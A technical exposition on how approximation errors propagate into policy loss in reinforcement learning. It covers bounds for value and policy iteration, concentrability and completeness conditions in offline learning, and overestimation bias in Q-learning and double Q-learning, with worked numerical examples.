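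Singh and Yee reach the same result by considering the state with the largest loss, L, and showing that L ≤ 2γδ + γL. When the algorithm estimates Q directly, the bound is 2δ/(1−γ), because the greedy policy then depends on the estimates without discounting. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis to minimax tasks, where the agent plans for the worst outcome of each action.

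Singh and Yee warn that a policy can lose little discounted return and still fail at the task. With γ = 0.9, a goal that is 50 steps away and gives a reward of 1 has a value of about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

### The combined bound for value iteration

Putting δ = ε/(1−γ) into the greedy-policy bound gives a loss of at most 2γε/(1−γ)² once the initial error has faded. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from errors adding up over the updates, and the other from the agent acting on the final estimate at every step.

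| Discount factor γ | Error in the values | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss, rewards in [0, 1] | ε at which the bound reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10ε | 180ε | 10 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 100ε | 19,800ε | 100 | 0.0051 |
| 0.999 | 1,000ε | 1,998,000ε | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

When γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, so the bound is uninformative once the error ε in each update exceeds about 0.005, which is one part in 20,000 of that range.

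The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound. In the cliff corridor at γ = 0.99, value iteration can rank the two actions wrongly only if the error in the values exceeds about 50, which requires ε above 0.5. For any smaller ε, the robot eventually walks straight and loses nothing, even where ε is a hundred times too large for the bound to be informative. The bound depends only on γ and ε, so it doesn't account for the gap between the actions' values.

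### Why policy iteration has the same bound

*Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1996) gives the bound 2γε/(1−γ)² for policy iteration too. The argument differs because each iteration evaluates the current policy afresh, so the evaluation error never exceeds ε and the losses instead accumulate over successive policies.

With exact evaluation, each new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. This can fail when evaluation has an error of ε. By the same comparison of two actions as before, taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one can lose up to 2γε compared with the old policy. Following the new policy throughout can lose this much at every step, so the new policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2γε/(1−γ).

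Let d_k be the largest loss of π_k relative to the optimal policy. An optimal first action followed by π_k would lose at most γd_k. The new policy may choose a worse first action, which costs up to 2γε, and may do worse than π_k afterwards, which costs up to γ × 2γε/(1−γ). Together,

d_{k+1} ≤ γd_k + 2γε + 2γ²ε/(1−γ) = γd_k + 2γε/(1−γ).

Repeating this over many iterations divides the last term by 1−γ once more, which gives 2γε/(1−γ)².

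Modified policy iteration lies between the two algorithms because it applies T_π a fixed number of times before it changes the policy. The same bound holds for any number of applications, although Lesner and Scherrer (2015), in *Non-Stationary Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, caution that ε generally depends on that number.

### A chain that attains the bound

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis constructed an MDP in which policy iteration loses as much as the bound allows. Scherrer and Lesner showed in 2012 that value iteration also loses this much in the same MDP.

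The states 1, 2, 3, … form a chain. In state 1, the only action is to stay, for a reward of 0. In any other state i, the agent can move to state i − 1 for a reward of 0, or stay for a negative reward r_i = −2(γ + γ² + … + γ^{i−1})ε. Moving is always optimal, and every state has an optimal value of 0. The rewards are negative only for convenience. Adding 1 to all of them changes no decision and puts them between 0 and 1 as long as ε is at most (1−γ)/(2γ), the value at which the bound stops being informative.

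With γ = 0.9 and everything measured in units of ε, staying gives a reward of −1.8 in state 2, −3.42 in state 3 and −4.88 in state 4. Value iteration starts from the correct values, V₀ = 0. The error at iteration k is −1 in state k, +1 in state k + 1 and 0 elsewhere.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate V₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving, according to V₁ | – | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
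| Staying, according to V₁ | −0.9 | −0.9 | −3.42 | −4.88 |
| Estimate V₂ | −0.9 | −1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Moving, according to V₂ | – | −0.81 | −1.71 | 1.71 |
| Staying, according to V₂ | −0.81 | −3.51 | −1.71 | −4.88 |

After the first iteration, moving out of state 2 has an estimated value of 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and staying has an estimated value of −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. Because the two actions tie, a greedy policy may stay. If it does, the agent faces the same state and estimates at the next step, so it stays again. It loses 1.8 at every step forever, for a total discounted loss of 18.

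The second update moves the old errors one state along the chain, shrinks them to 0.9, and adds the new errors. The value of state 2 is now 1.9 too low and that of state 3 is 1.9 too high. The greedy policy is correct again in state 2, where it moves, but in state 3 staying and moving are tied. If the policy breaks the tie by staying, it stays in state 3 forever and loses 34.2.

Each further iteration moves the tie to the next state and increases the return the agent can lose there. After 10 iterations the agent can lose 117 in state 11, and after 50 iterations it can lose 179 in state 51. The loss approaches 180, which equals the bound for γ = 0.9. Agents that start further up the chain also lose return, because they move down until they reach the bad state and then stay there.

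The example does not depend on the tie. If the cost of staying were slightly lower in every state, staying would be the only greedy action in the bad state, and the loss would hardly change.

The same errors produce the same ties in policy iteration. Its second policy stays in state 2, which gives state 2 a true value of −18 and state 3 a value of −16.2. Errors of −1 and +1 change these to −19 and −15.2. In state 3, moving then has an estimated value of 0.9 × (−19) = −17.1, and staying has −3.42 + 0.9 × (−15.2) = −17.1. Because the two actions tie, the next policy can stay in state 3 and lose 34.2, even though the evaluation is never wrong by more than 1.

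Unlike a fall from the cliff, staying in the bad state is an error that the agent could correct at any step with one move. This limits the loss from each stay to less than 18. But a fixed policy makes the same choice each time it is in the same state, so it repeats the error and the total loss approaches 180.

Scherrer gives an even simpler chain, with a finite number of states and a choice of actions only in the last one. Each iteration underestimates the value of a single state. These errors accumulate along the chain until the estimate for the state before the last is so low that the agent accepts a penalty to avoid entering it. When errors are measured by their span, this example attains the corresponding bound exactly.

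### When the estimates settle

The worst-case loss in both chains occurs only if the errors move to a different state at every iteration. If the estimates converge instead, the loss grows only linearly with the effective horizon.

Let β be the largest change that one exact update would make to an estimate V, so β = ‖TV − V‖∞. By contraction, V is within β/(1−γ) of V∗. For the greedy policy π, T_πV equals TV, so V is also within β/(1−γ) of V_π. The update shrinks both distances by at least a factor of γ, so TV is within γβ/(1−γ) of both V∗ and V_π. The value of π is therefore at most 2γβ/(1−γ) below optimal in any state.

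If value iteration converges to an estimate V, then V = TV + e and β is at most ε. At γ = 0.99, the loss is then at most 198ε, a hundredth of the general bound. A constant bias in the updates can lead to such convergence.

β also has a practical advantage. Singh and Yee point out that computing δ requires knowing V∗, whereas value iteration produces the change between successive estimates as it runs. When the updates are approximate, using this change still requires accounting for their error.

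### Cycling through recent policies

In the chain, each policy is wrong in only one state, and that state changes at the next iteration. An agent that alternates between the last two policies stays in the bad state once, then leaves when it follows the older policy, so it loses less than 18 instead of almost 180.

Scherrer and Lesner turned this into a general method. Value iteration runs as before, but the agent keeps the last m greedy policies. It takes its first action from the newest, its second from the one before, and so on to the oldest, then starts again with the newest. In the limit of many iterations, the loss is at most

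2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)).

For m = 1 this is the original bound, and as m grows it falls to 2γε/(1−γ).

The cycle helps because each update adds one greedy step in front of the previous estimate. Apart from errors, the latest estimate is therefore the value of following the newest policy for one step, then the policy before it for the next step, and so on. It can be a poor estimate of the value of repeating the newest policy. For a long cycle, the latest estimate, before its own error is added, is within γε/(1−γ) of both V∗ and the cycle's true value, so the cycle's true value is at most 2γε/(1−γ) below V∗.

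For γ = 0.99, the bound falls as follows:

| Policies in the cycle, m | Bound on the loss | ε at which the bound reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,800ε | 0.005 |
| 2 | 9,950ε | 0.010 |
| 10 | 2,071ε | 0.048 |
| 100 | 312ε | 0.32 |
| no limit | 198ε | 0.505 |

Cycling through m policies requires storing all of them in memory. A cycle about as long as the effective horizon gives most of the benefit, and doubling that length changes little. Value iteration already produces these policies, so it needs no extra computation.

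Policy iteration has to change more, because it must evaluate the whole cycle at each iteration. Scherrer and Lesner give one version with a fixed m and another that keeps every policy since the start. The second version reaches the limit 2γε/(1−γ), but its bound has an extra term, 2(k−1)γ^k times the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99 and values up to 100, that term is still 8.6 after 1,000 iterations. The second version's policies may also get worse from one iteration to the next, even without errors.

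The bound remains tight for longer cycles. Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, modified the chain so that the bad action moves the agent m − 1 states up instead of leaving it in place. The next m − 1 policies bring it back to the state where it started, and the newest policy then chooses the bad action again. The agent incurs the penalty once every m steps, and its loss equals the bound at every iteration. Their proof covers every cycle length and every form of modified policy iteration, including the ordinary form with a single policy, for which tightness had also been unknown.

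They also describe a simpler way to reach a linear bound, which is to ignore all rewards after some step T and compute a separate policy for each of the T steps, working backwards from the end. The errors then reduce the discounted reward by at most 2ε(1−γ^T)/(1−γ), and ignoring the later rewards loses at most another γ^T/(1−γ) if each is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and T = 459, the total loss is at most about 3.0. A cycle of 100 policies has a bound of about 3.1 and needs less than a quarter of the memory.

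Neither method makes the updates more accurate. The bounds still depend on the largest error at any iteration, so one very noisy recent update can make them too loose to be useful.

### Averaging the errors

Many errors come from random sampling. An average estimated from a few simulated transitions will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Value iteration computes each estimate from only the latest one, so these errors do little to cancel each other out.

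Dynamic policy programming keeps a running total instead. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, give each action in each state a preference Ψ(s, a), and make actions with higher preferences more likely. The update is

Ψ_{k+1}(s, a) = Ψ_k(s, a) + r(s, a) + γE[MΨ_k(s′)] − MΨ_k(s).

Here MΨ(s) is an average of the preferences in state s that gives more weight to higher ones, or their maximum. Each iteration adds to an action's preference an estimate of how much better or worse that action is than the current policy. If there is a single best action, its preference converges to V∗(s), while the preferences of the others fall without limit.

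A real difference between two actions therefore grows in proportion to the number of iterations, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose one action is better by 0.1 and the estimate for each action is off by +1 or −1 at random. A single pair of estimates ranks the actions wrongly a quarter of the time. After 10,000 iterations, the real difference adds up to 1,000 and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 141, so a wrong ranking is very unlikely.

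The bound on the loss is 2γε̄/(1−γ)², where ε̄ is the limit of the maximum norm of the average of all errors so far. If the errors are independent, bounded and zero on average, ε̄ is 0 and the policy converges to the optimal one. The corresponding bound for value iteration stays at 2γ/(1−γ)² times the size of the noise, however long the algorithm runs.

Azar and colleagues compared a sampling version of their method with Q-learning, which updates action values from sampled transitions, and with value iteration on a model learned from all the samples. Each of the three test problems had about 2,500 states, with γ = 0.995. In the "combination lock", for example, the correct action moves the agent one state towards the goal and the wrong one sends it back to a random earlier state. The algorithms had the same computing time and 100,000 samples for each state and action. The largest loss over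 all states and actions, averaged over 50 runs, was:

| Problem | Dynamic policy programming | Q-learning, best setting | Value iteration with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with random jumps | 0.05 | 4.08 | 16.60 |
| Combination lock | 0.20 | 18.18 | 69.33 |
| Grid | 0.32 | 1.46 | 5.67 |

These results support the method for problems where sampling noise is the main difficulty and a simulator can supply samples for every state. Because computing time was fixed, the results also depend on how fast each algorithm ran, so they do not isolate the effect of averaging.

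The factor 1/(1−γ)² remains in the bound for dynamic policy programming. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, obtained a bound that depends on the average error and grows only linearly with 1/(1−γ). They analysed value iteration with a penalty for changing the policy too much. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. In each state, the policy that best balances estimated value against this penalty is

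π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp(Q_k(s, a)/λ).

If the first policy chooses all actions with equal probability, repeating this step gives probabilities proportional to exp((Q₀ + Q₁ + … + Q_k)/λ). The policy therefore ranks actions by the average of all past estimates. After k iterations, a new estimate moves the average by only about 1/k of the difference between the two, so the average settles even if the individual estimates keep changing. This is why the horizon appears only once in the bound, as it does for any estimate that has settled.

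The averaging depends on penalising distance from the previous policy. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning of language models commonly penalises distance from a fixed pretrained model instead. That penalty alone does not add up past estimates.

An ordinary average gives a very noisy iteration the same weight as an accurate one. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) keeps the linear dependence on the horizon but gives less weight to iterations with large errors, by penalising policy changes more strongly in those iterations. The weights must not rise sharply from one iteration to the next, because such jumps add to the bound.

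Averaging also makes early errors fade slowly. An error of 50 in the first iteration still contributes 0.05 to the average after 1,000 iterations, whereas value iteration at γ = 0.99 would have shrunk it to about 0.002. Even without errors, the bound for dynamic policy programming falls only as 1/k after k iterations. With γ = 0.99 and values up to 100, it takes about 7.9 million iterations to guarantee a loss below 1, compared with 986 for value iteration. The experiments reached good policies in far fewer iterations than this guarantee requires.

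Averaging also does not remove an error that is the same at every iteration. If the family of functions cannot represent the value of some state, the estimate for that state may be too high every time, and the average will be too high by the same amount. In a large problem, the algorithm also has to approximate the running average, for instance with a neural network, which can add more bias. And ε̄ is still a maximum-norm error, which regression on training data may not keep small.

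## When errors are small on the training data but large where the policy goes

Regression, the usual way to fit a value function to samples, keeps the average squared error on the training data small, but the maximum error, which the bounds above use, can still be large. A policy may spend most of its time in states that are rare in the data, where the errors can be large. A guarantee on return therefore also needs a limit on how much more often policies visit a state than the state appears in the data.

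### From average error to the policy's error

Let ν be the distribution of states in the data, and d the distribution of states that some policy visits at some step. If d(s) is at most C·ν(s) in every state, then for any error e(s)

E_d|e| = Σ d(s)|e(s)| ≤ C · Σ ν(s)|e(s)| = C · E_ν|e|.

The concentrability coefficient is the smallest C for which this holds at every step under every policy. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) defines it the same way for state-action pairs.

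Suppose a robot works in a hall and a storeroom, and at each step it can stay or change rooms. The data come from the hall 99% of the time and from the storeroom 1% of the time. A policy can keep the robot in the storeroom, so C = 1/0.01 = 100. If the error is 0 in the hall and 0.01 in the storeroom, the average error is 0.0001 on the data but 0.01 for a robot that stays in the storeroom.

A coefficient of 100 is small compared with the weights that can arise when a method compares whole episodes instead of states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's return from another policy's episodes by giving more weight to those the new policy would produce more often. Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions, the recorded actions were chosen uniformly at random, and the new policy always takes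 the same action. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded episode in a million matches the new policy, and its weight is 2^20. But half of all recorded steps contain the new policy's action, so the concentrability coefficient for state-action pairs is only 2.

### A bound with average errors

In 2008 Antos, Szepesvári and Munos published a bound for approximate policy iteration, which Farahmand and colleagues quote as typical. Write ‖e‖_{p,ν} for (E_ν|e|^p)^{1/p}, which is the root-mean-square error on the data if p = 2. After K iterations,

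‖Q∗ − Q_{π_K}‖_{p,ρ} ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)²) · (C^{1/p} · max_k ‖ε_k‖_{p,ν} + γ^{K/p−1} R_max).

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states for which we want the guarantee, and R_max is the largest reward. The Bellman residual ε_k is the difference between the estimate at iteration k and the result of one exact update of it for the current policy. The coefficient is

C = (1−γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} c(m),

where c(m) is the largest ratio d(s)/ν(s) after m steps from ρ, with a free choice of policy at each step. The weights in this sum add up to 1, so C is a weighted average of the ratios c(m).

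For the robot, let γ = 0.9 and p = 2, with the errors above as the residuals and the hall as the start. The factors are then:

- 2γ/(1−γ)² is 180, as in the maximum-norm bound.
- Some policy puts the robot in the storeroom at any given step, so every c(m) is 100 and C is 100.
- The root-mean-square error on the data is 0.001. Multiplying it by √C = 10 gives 0.01, the true error in the storeroom.
- With rewards of at most 1, the last term adds about 1.0 to the bound after 100 iterations and 0.005 after 200.

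The loss is therefore at most about 1.8, out of a largest possible return of 10. This bound depends on the environment as well as the data. If a faulty door kept the robot out of the storeroom at least 95% of the time whatever it did, C would fall to 5 and the bound to about 0.4, with the same data and errors.

### Expected ratios instead of the largest one

Farahmand and colleagues replaced the largest density ratio with an average. Let w(s) = d(s)/ν(s). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

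E_d|e| = E_ν[w|e|] ≤ √(E_ν[w²]) · √(E_ν[e²]).

The expected squared ratio E_ν[w²] equals E_d[w], the average ratio in the states that the policy visits. A very high ratio therefore matters little if the policy rarely visits the state. Suppose the policy spends 1% of its time in a state that makes up 0.01% of the data, a ratio of 100, and elsewhere the ratio is close to 1. The older bound multiplies the root-mean-square error by √100 = 10, while the new bound multiplies it by √E_d[w], which is about 1.4.

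Their example is a chain of 1,000 states with a single policy, under which a robot drifts towards state 1. The robot starts somewhere between states 400 and 600, and the data are uniform over the chain. At first the largest ratio is about 5 and the root of the expected squared ratio is about 2.2. As the policy's distribution gathers in state 1, the largest ratio, which is at that state, approaches the number of states, N = 1,000, and the other ratios approach 0. The root of the expected squared ratio therefore approaches √(N²/N) = √N, or about 32.

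Farahmand and colleagues conclude that their bound on the loss grows as N^{1/4}, while the older one grows as N^{1/2}. This seems too optimistic for the chain. If the error is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, its root-mean-square size on uniform data is 1/√N, but the error is 1 at every step once a policy has settled in state 1. The multiplier on the root-mean-square error must therefore be at least √N. Their theorem also gives √N, because the coefficients are squared inside a square root. The new bound improves on the old one when the policy spends only a small part of its time in poorly covered states, as in the 1% example.

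The new coefficient for value iteration is also smaller because it uses one policy for the whole sum, while the older coefficient uses the worst policies for each m separately. In some MDPs this difference is arbitrarily large.

### Late errors count most

The bound of Antos and colleagues depends on the largest error at any iteration. In the bound of Farahmand and colleagues, the weight of the error at iteration k depends on

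α_k = (1−γ)γ^{K−k−1}/(1−γ^{K+1}),

which shrinks by the factor γ with each iteration further from the end. With γ = 0.9, an error made 10 iterations before the last counts 35% as much as one in the last iteration, and an error made 50 iterations before counts 0.5% as much. (A parameter of the theorem splits this discounting between the errors and the coefficients. These figures apply all of it to the errors.)

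An algorithm with a limited number of samples should therefore use more of them in later iterations. Farahmand and colleagues tested this using value iteration, with values stored in a table, on a chain of 100 states and two actions. Every 20 iterations, the algorithm discarded its old samples and drew new ones from a random walk. One version drew the same number each time, and the other drew exponentially more each time. The fixed schedule used about 0.1% more samples in total. Over 200 iterations, the growing schedule produced a clearly lower average error in the action values. The experiment covered one small MDP and measured the error of the estimates rather than the return of the resulting policy. The advice also does not apply to algorithms that average all their past estimates, where early errors fade slowly.

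### Covering only the optimal policy

The coefficient C takes all policies into account, including bad ones. If the storeroom is useless and the best policy stays in the hall, C is still 100. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) notes that bad policies can make C exponentially large in the effective horizon, even when good policies stay close to the data.

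Some algorithms avoid this problem. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares the loss of several algorithms when each greedy step has an average error of at most ε under ν. The bound for ordinary policy iteration requires ν to cover the states that any policy might reach. Conservative policy iteration, which moves only part of the way towards each new greedy policy, has a bound that requires ν to cover only the states the optimal policy reaches. For the robot that should stay in the hall, the coefficient measuring this coverage is 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

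Conservative policy iteration can take many more iterations than ordinary policy iteration, on the order of γ/ε² compared with log(1/ε)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is about 9,000 iterations instead of 46. Policy search by dynamic programming combines the better coefficient with the smaller number of iterations. It puts each new policy in front of all the earlier ones, much like the cycles of policies that Scherrer and Lesner studied, so it has to store every policy.

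An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot collect new samples to check its policy. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic and assume low values where data are scarce. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that pessimistic methods need the data to cover just one good policy.

### What fitted Q-iteration needs

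Fitted Q-iteration is value iteration with a regression at each update. The inputs are the state-action pairs in the data, and the targets are r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), computed with the previous estimate Q. Chen and Jiang analysed it under these conditions:

- Concentrability: C is finite and not too large.
- Realizability: the class of functions F from which the regression picks its estimate contains Q∗.
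- Completeness: if F contains a function, it also contains the exact Bellman update of that function.

If F is finite, completeness implies realizability. The algorithm then loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value, with probability 1−δ, given a number of samples of the order of

C · ln(|F|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴).

The number of samples grows in proportion to C, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

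Chen and Jiang also showed that in some problems no data distribution keeps C small. Their example is a tree with two actions at each step, which after 20 steps has 2^20 leaves, about a million. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one where the probability is slightly higher. However we distribute the data, some leaf receives at most a millionth of them, yet a policy can reach that leaf with certainty. C is therefore at least a million, and any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even with a realizable class and suitable functions for the updates.

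Many environments have more structure than this tree. Chen and Jiang give the example of an agent that sees camera images generated from a small number of hidden positions. There is always a data distribution for which C is at most the number of positions times the number of actions, however many different images there are. With 50 positions and 4 actions, that bound is 200.

### Errors that grow without completeness

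In supervised learning, a larger function class can only improve the best possible fit. But adding a function to a class can break completeness, because the class must then also contain the new function's update, the update of that update, and so on.

A small example shows what can happen without completeness. State A leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The class contains the functions that give A the value θ and B the value 2θ, for any number θ, so it contains the truth at θ = 0. One exact update of (θ, 2θ) gives (2γθ, 2γθ), which is not in the class unless θ = 0. With equal amounts of data from A and B, regression picks the θ′ that minimises

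(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)²,

which is θ′ = 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.9 the error grows by 8% at every iteration and is 47 times as large after 50, although no state is more than twice as frequent under the policy as in the data.

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) explain in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* that this happens because regression and the Bellman operator suit different norms. The Bellman operator shrinks errors in the maximum norm and in averages weighted by how often the policy visits each state, but regression weights errors by how often each state occurs in the data. They propose reweighting the samples in each regression to match the policy's discounted visits.

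In the example, a policy that starts equally often in A and B makes 5% of its discounted visits to A and 95% to B. Weighting the regression by these visits gives θ′ = 0.91θ, which leaves 1% of the error after 50 iterations. In general, if visits are discounted by a factor β between γ² and 1, each iteration multiplies the error by at most γ/√β, so completeness is unnecessary.

In practice the agent has to estimate the weights from data, which requires a second function class that can represent them. The proof also assumes a convex function class, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed size. The method evaluates one given policy, so it does not by itself find the best one.

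### Exponential amplification with linear values

In the two-state example, one algorithm fails, but another could succeed by learning the two transitions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a stronger kind of lower bound, which applies to every algorithm, under conditions that would make supervised learning easy. They assume that the action values of every policy are linear in d known features, and that the data cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's return to within a constant error. When H = 1, the problem is ordinary regression, and a number of samples polynomial in d is enough.

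Take d = 8. Each level of the MDP has four ordinary states and a special one, and the data contain only the ordinary states. For one of the two actions, the ordinary states have the feature vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄, each of length 1. The special state has the vector (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/2, also of length 1. An amplification step then works as follows:

1. Suppose the estimates for all four ordinary states at some level are too high by x.
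2. A linear function must then overestimate the special state by (x + x + x + x)/2 = 2x.
3. At the level before, that action leads from every ordinary state to the special one, without a reward. All four ordinary states there are now too high by 2x, and their special state by 4x.

Over 20 levels the error grows by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Suppose the ordinary states at the last level give a random reward of 1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 2^−20. The return from the special state at the start is then 0 or 1, respectively. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 4^20 samples, or about a trillion.

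Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that help avoid this problem. The first is low distribution shift. Their upper bound on the squared error contains a product C₁ × C₂ × … × C_H, where each factor measures how far the next step's features go beyond the data. Over 20 steps, the product is 6.7 if each factor is 1.1 and about a million if each is 2. The second condition is completeness for the policy being evaluated, under which a polynomial number of samples is enough. Having linear values for every policy does not guarantee completeness. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that in the linear case neither condition implies the other.

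### Coverage without completeness

The special states never appear in Wang and colleagues' data, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Their result left open whether a small coefficient together with realizability would be enough. Chen and Jiang had conjectured that it would not, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their MDPs, the coefficient C is at most 16 and there are only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With fewer, it can lose a constant fraction of the largest possible return.

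The agent's only real decision is at the start. Action 1 has a known value, equivalent to a 3/8 chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action 2 leads to a random state in a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states. From there, the agent moves to the rewarding state with probability α and otherwise to a zero-reward state. The intermediate states outside the subset lead to a third state, Z, with probability β and otherwise to the zero-reward state. No policy can reach the states outside the subset, but the data include them.

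| | Share of states in the subset | α | β | Data leading to the paying state | Data leading to Z | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2 |

The overall frequencies are the same in both cases. The reward in Z differs, but the data don't include it, and concentrability doesn't require them to, because no policy reaches Z. An algorithm can distinguish the cases only if it sees the same intermediate states repeatedly, and the more states there are, the more samples this takes. Foster and colleagues call the harmful extra data over-coverage.

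Completeness would rule this example out. Applying case 1's update to case 2's value function gives (1/4)·γ/(1−γ) inside the subset and (3/4)·γ/(1−γ) outside it. These values depend on the subset, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible subset, and learning with a class that large takes many samples anyway.

The construction works even with three steps, so the difficulty does not come from a long horizon. Using data from real policies does not help much either. Foster and colleagues show that the number of samples must then be either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in C or in the effective horizon.

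Other assumptions can replace completeness. With deterministic transitions, concentrability and realizability are enough. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability is also enough with random transitions under a stricter form of coverage, in which no transition probability P(s′ | s, a) exceeds C times the frequency of s′ in the data. Chen and Jiang proved that an agent needs only coverage if it has a class of models that contains the true MDP.

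### When the data cover only the optimal policy

Completeness is not always enough either when the data cover the optimal policy but not all others. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows this by constructing MDPs with only four candidate value functions, where realizability and completeness both hold but the number of samples needed can still grow with the square root of the number of states.

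In their example, the agent first chooses between two actions with average rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The better one leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a final state where the data show which action to take. The other leads to a final state where one of two actions gives a reward of 1, but neither appears in the data. The agent must therefore identify the better first action. It can compare the rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or wait until the same intermediate state appears twice in the data. Before then, it knows the true value function is one of four, but not which policy is safe.

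Liu and colleagues therefore split the loss into an estimation error and a "decision complexity", which measures how hard it is to choose a policy that does well under every value function still consistent with the data. They give three conditions that limit the estimation error and three that limit the decision complexity. For example, completeness limits the estimation error, and a large gap between the best and second-best actions limits the decision complexity. Combining any condition from the first set with any from the second makes learning possible, and seven of the nine combinations are new.

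A penalty for moving away from a reference policy also limits the decision complexity. With this penalty, Liu and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed for a loss of ε from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, that is a reduction from 100 million samples to 10,000.

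## How errors grow in learned Q-functions

Like fitted Q-iteration, Q-learning trains its estimates on targets that contain its own earlier estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. For an action that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the target is

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

These targets can still be inaccurate when the data cover every state and action, because taking the maximum tends to select actions whose estimated values are too high. The targets can therefore be too high on average even if the errors in the estimates average zero.

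### How the maximum turns noise into bias

Suppose every action in s′ has a true value of 10, and each estimate has an independent error, spread evenly between −1 and 1. No single estimate is biased, but with two actions the higher estimate averages 10.33. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this bias for n equally good actions and errors between −ε and ε. If we rescale the errors to lie between 0 and 1, the largest of them averages n/(n+1). Scaling back gives

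c = 2ε · n/(n+1) − ε = ε(n−1)/(n+1).

The target discounts this once, so the estimate for the previous state is too high by γc. One state further back, the target inherits that bias and the maximum adds another c, which gives γ(γc + c). After k steps the bias is γc + γ²c + … + γ^k c. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1:

| Number of actions | Bias 1 step back | 10 steps back | 100 steps back | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
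| 2 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 20.9 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 6.3 | 41.8 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 7.7 | 51.4 | 81 |

If every estimate had a constant error of +1, the limit would be 99. With five actions, unbiased noise does two-thirds as much damage.

The table shows the worst case, in which all actions are equally good in every state. If the best action leads the others by more than 2ε, noise can't change which action ranks first, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more overestimation in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in board games, where few moves are.

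This bias grows with the distance from the goal, so it can change the agent's choices, which a constant bias would not do. Suppose a robot with five actions receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and nothing otherwise. If ε = 0.1, c is 0.067. With γ = 0.95, the correct action one step earlier has a true value of 0.95 but an estimate of 0.95 × 1.067 = 1.013. This exceeds the value of entering the goal, so the robot may circle nearby instead. Thrun and Schwartz show that this reversal occurs when γ exceeds 1/(1+c), which is 0.9375 here.

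They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle, but learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of their function approximators often produced values at least 10 above the correct ones, although the largest reward was 1.

### Double Q-learning

The bias arises because the same errors determine which action is chosen and what value it receives. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt proposed learning two estimates, A and B, from different samples, then using A to choose the action and B to estimate its value. If an action is chosen because A's error happens to be high, B's error for that action still averages zero. The target is then unbiased when the actions are equally good, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) illustrates.

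When the actions differ in value, the target can be too low. Suppose their true values are 10 and 9, again with errors between −1 and 1. The worse action has the higher value in A one time in eight, so B's value for the chosen action averages 9.875, which is 0.125 too low. The ordinary maximum is only 0.042 too high on average. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) cites van Hasselt's proof that the double estimate tends to be slightly low.

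Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate Q-values with a neural network. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and an older copy estimates its value. The two networks share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction of overestimation as partial. If the data lack an action, both networks can also make the same error about its value, which double Q-learning can't remove.

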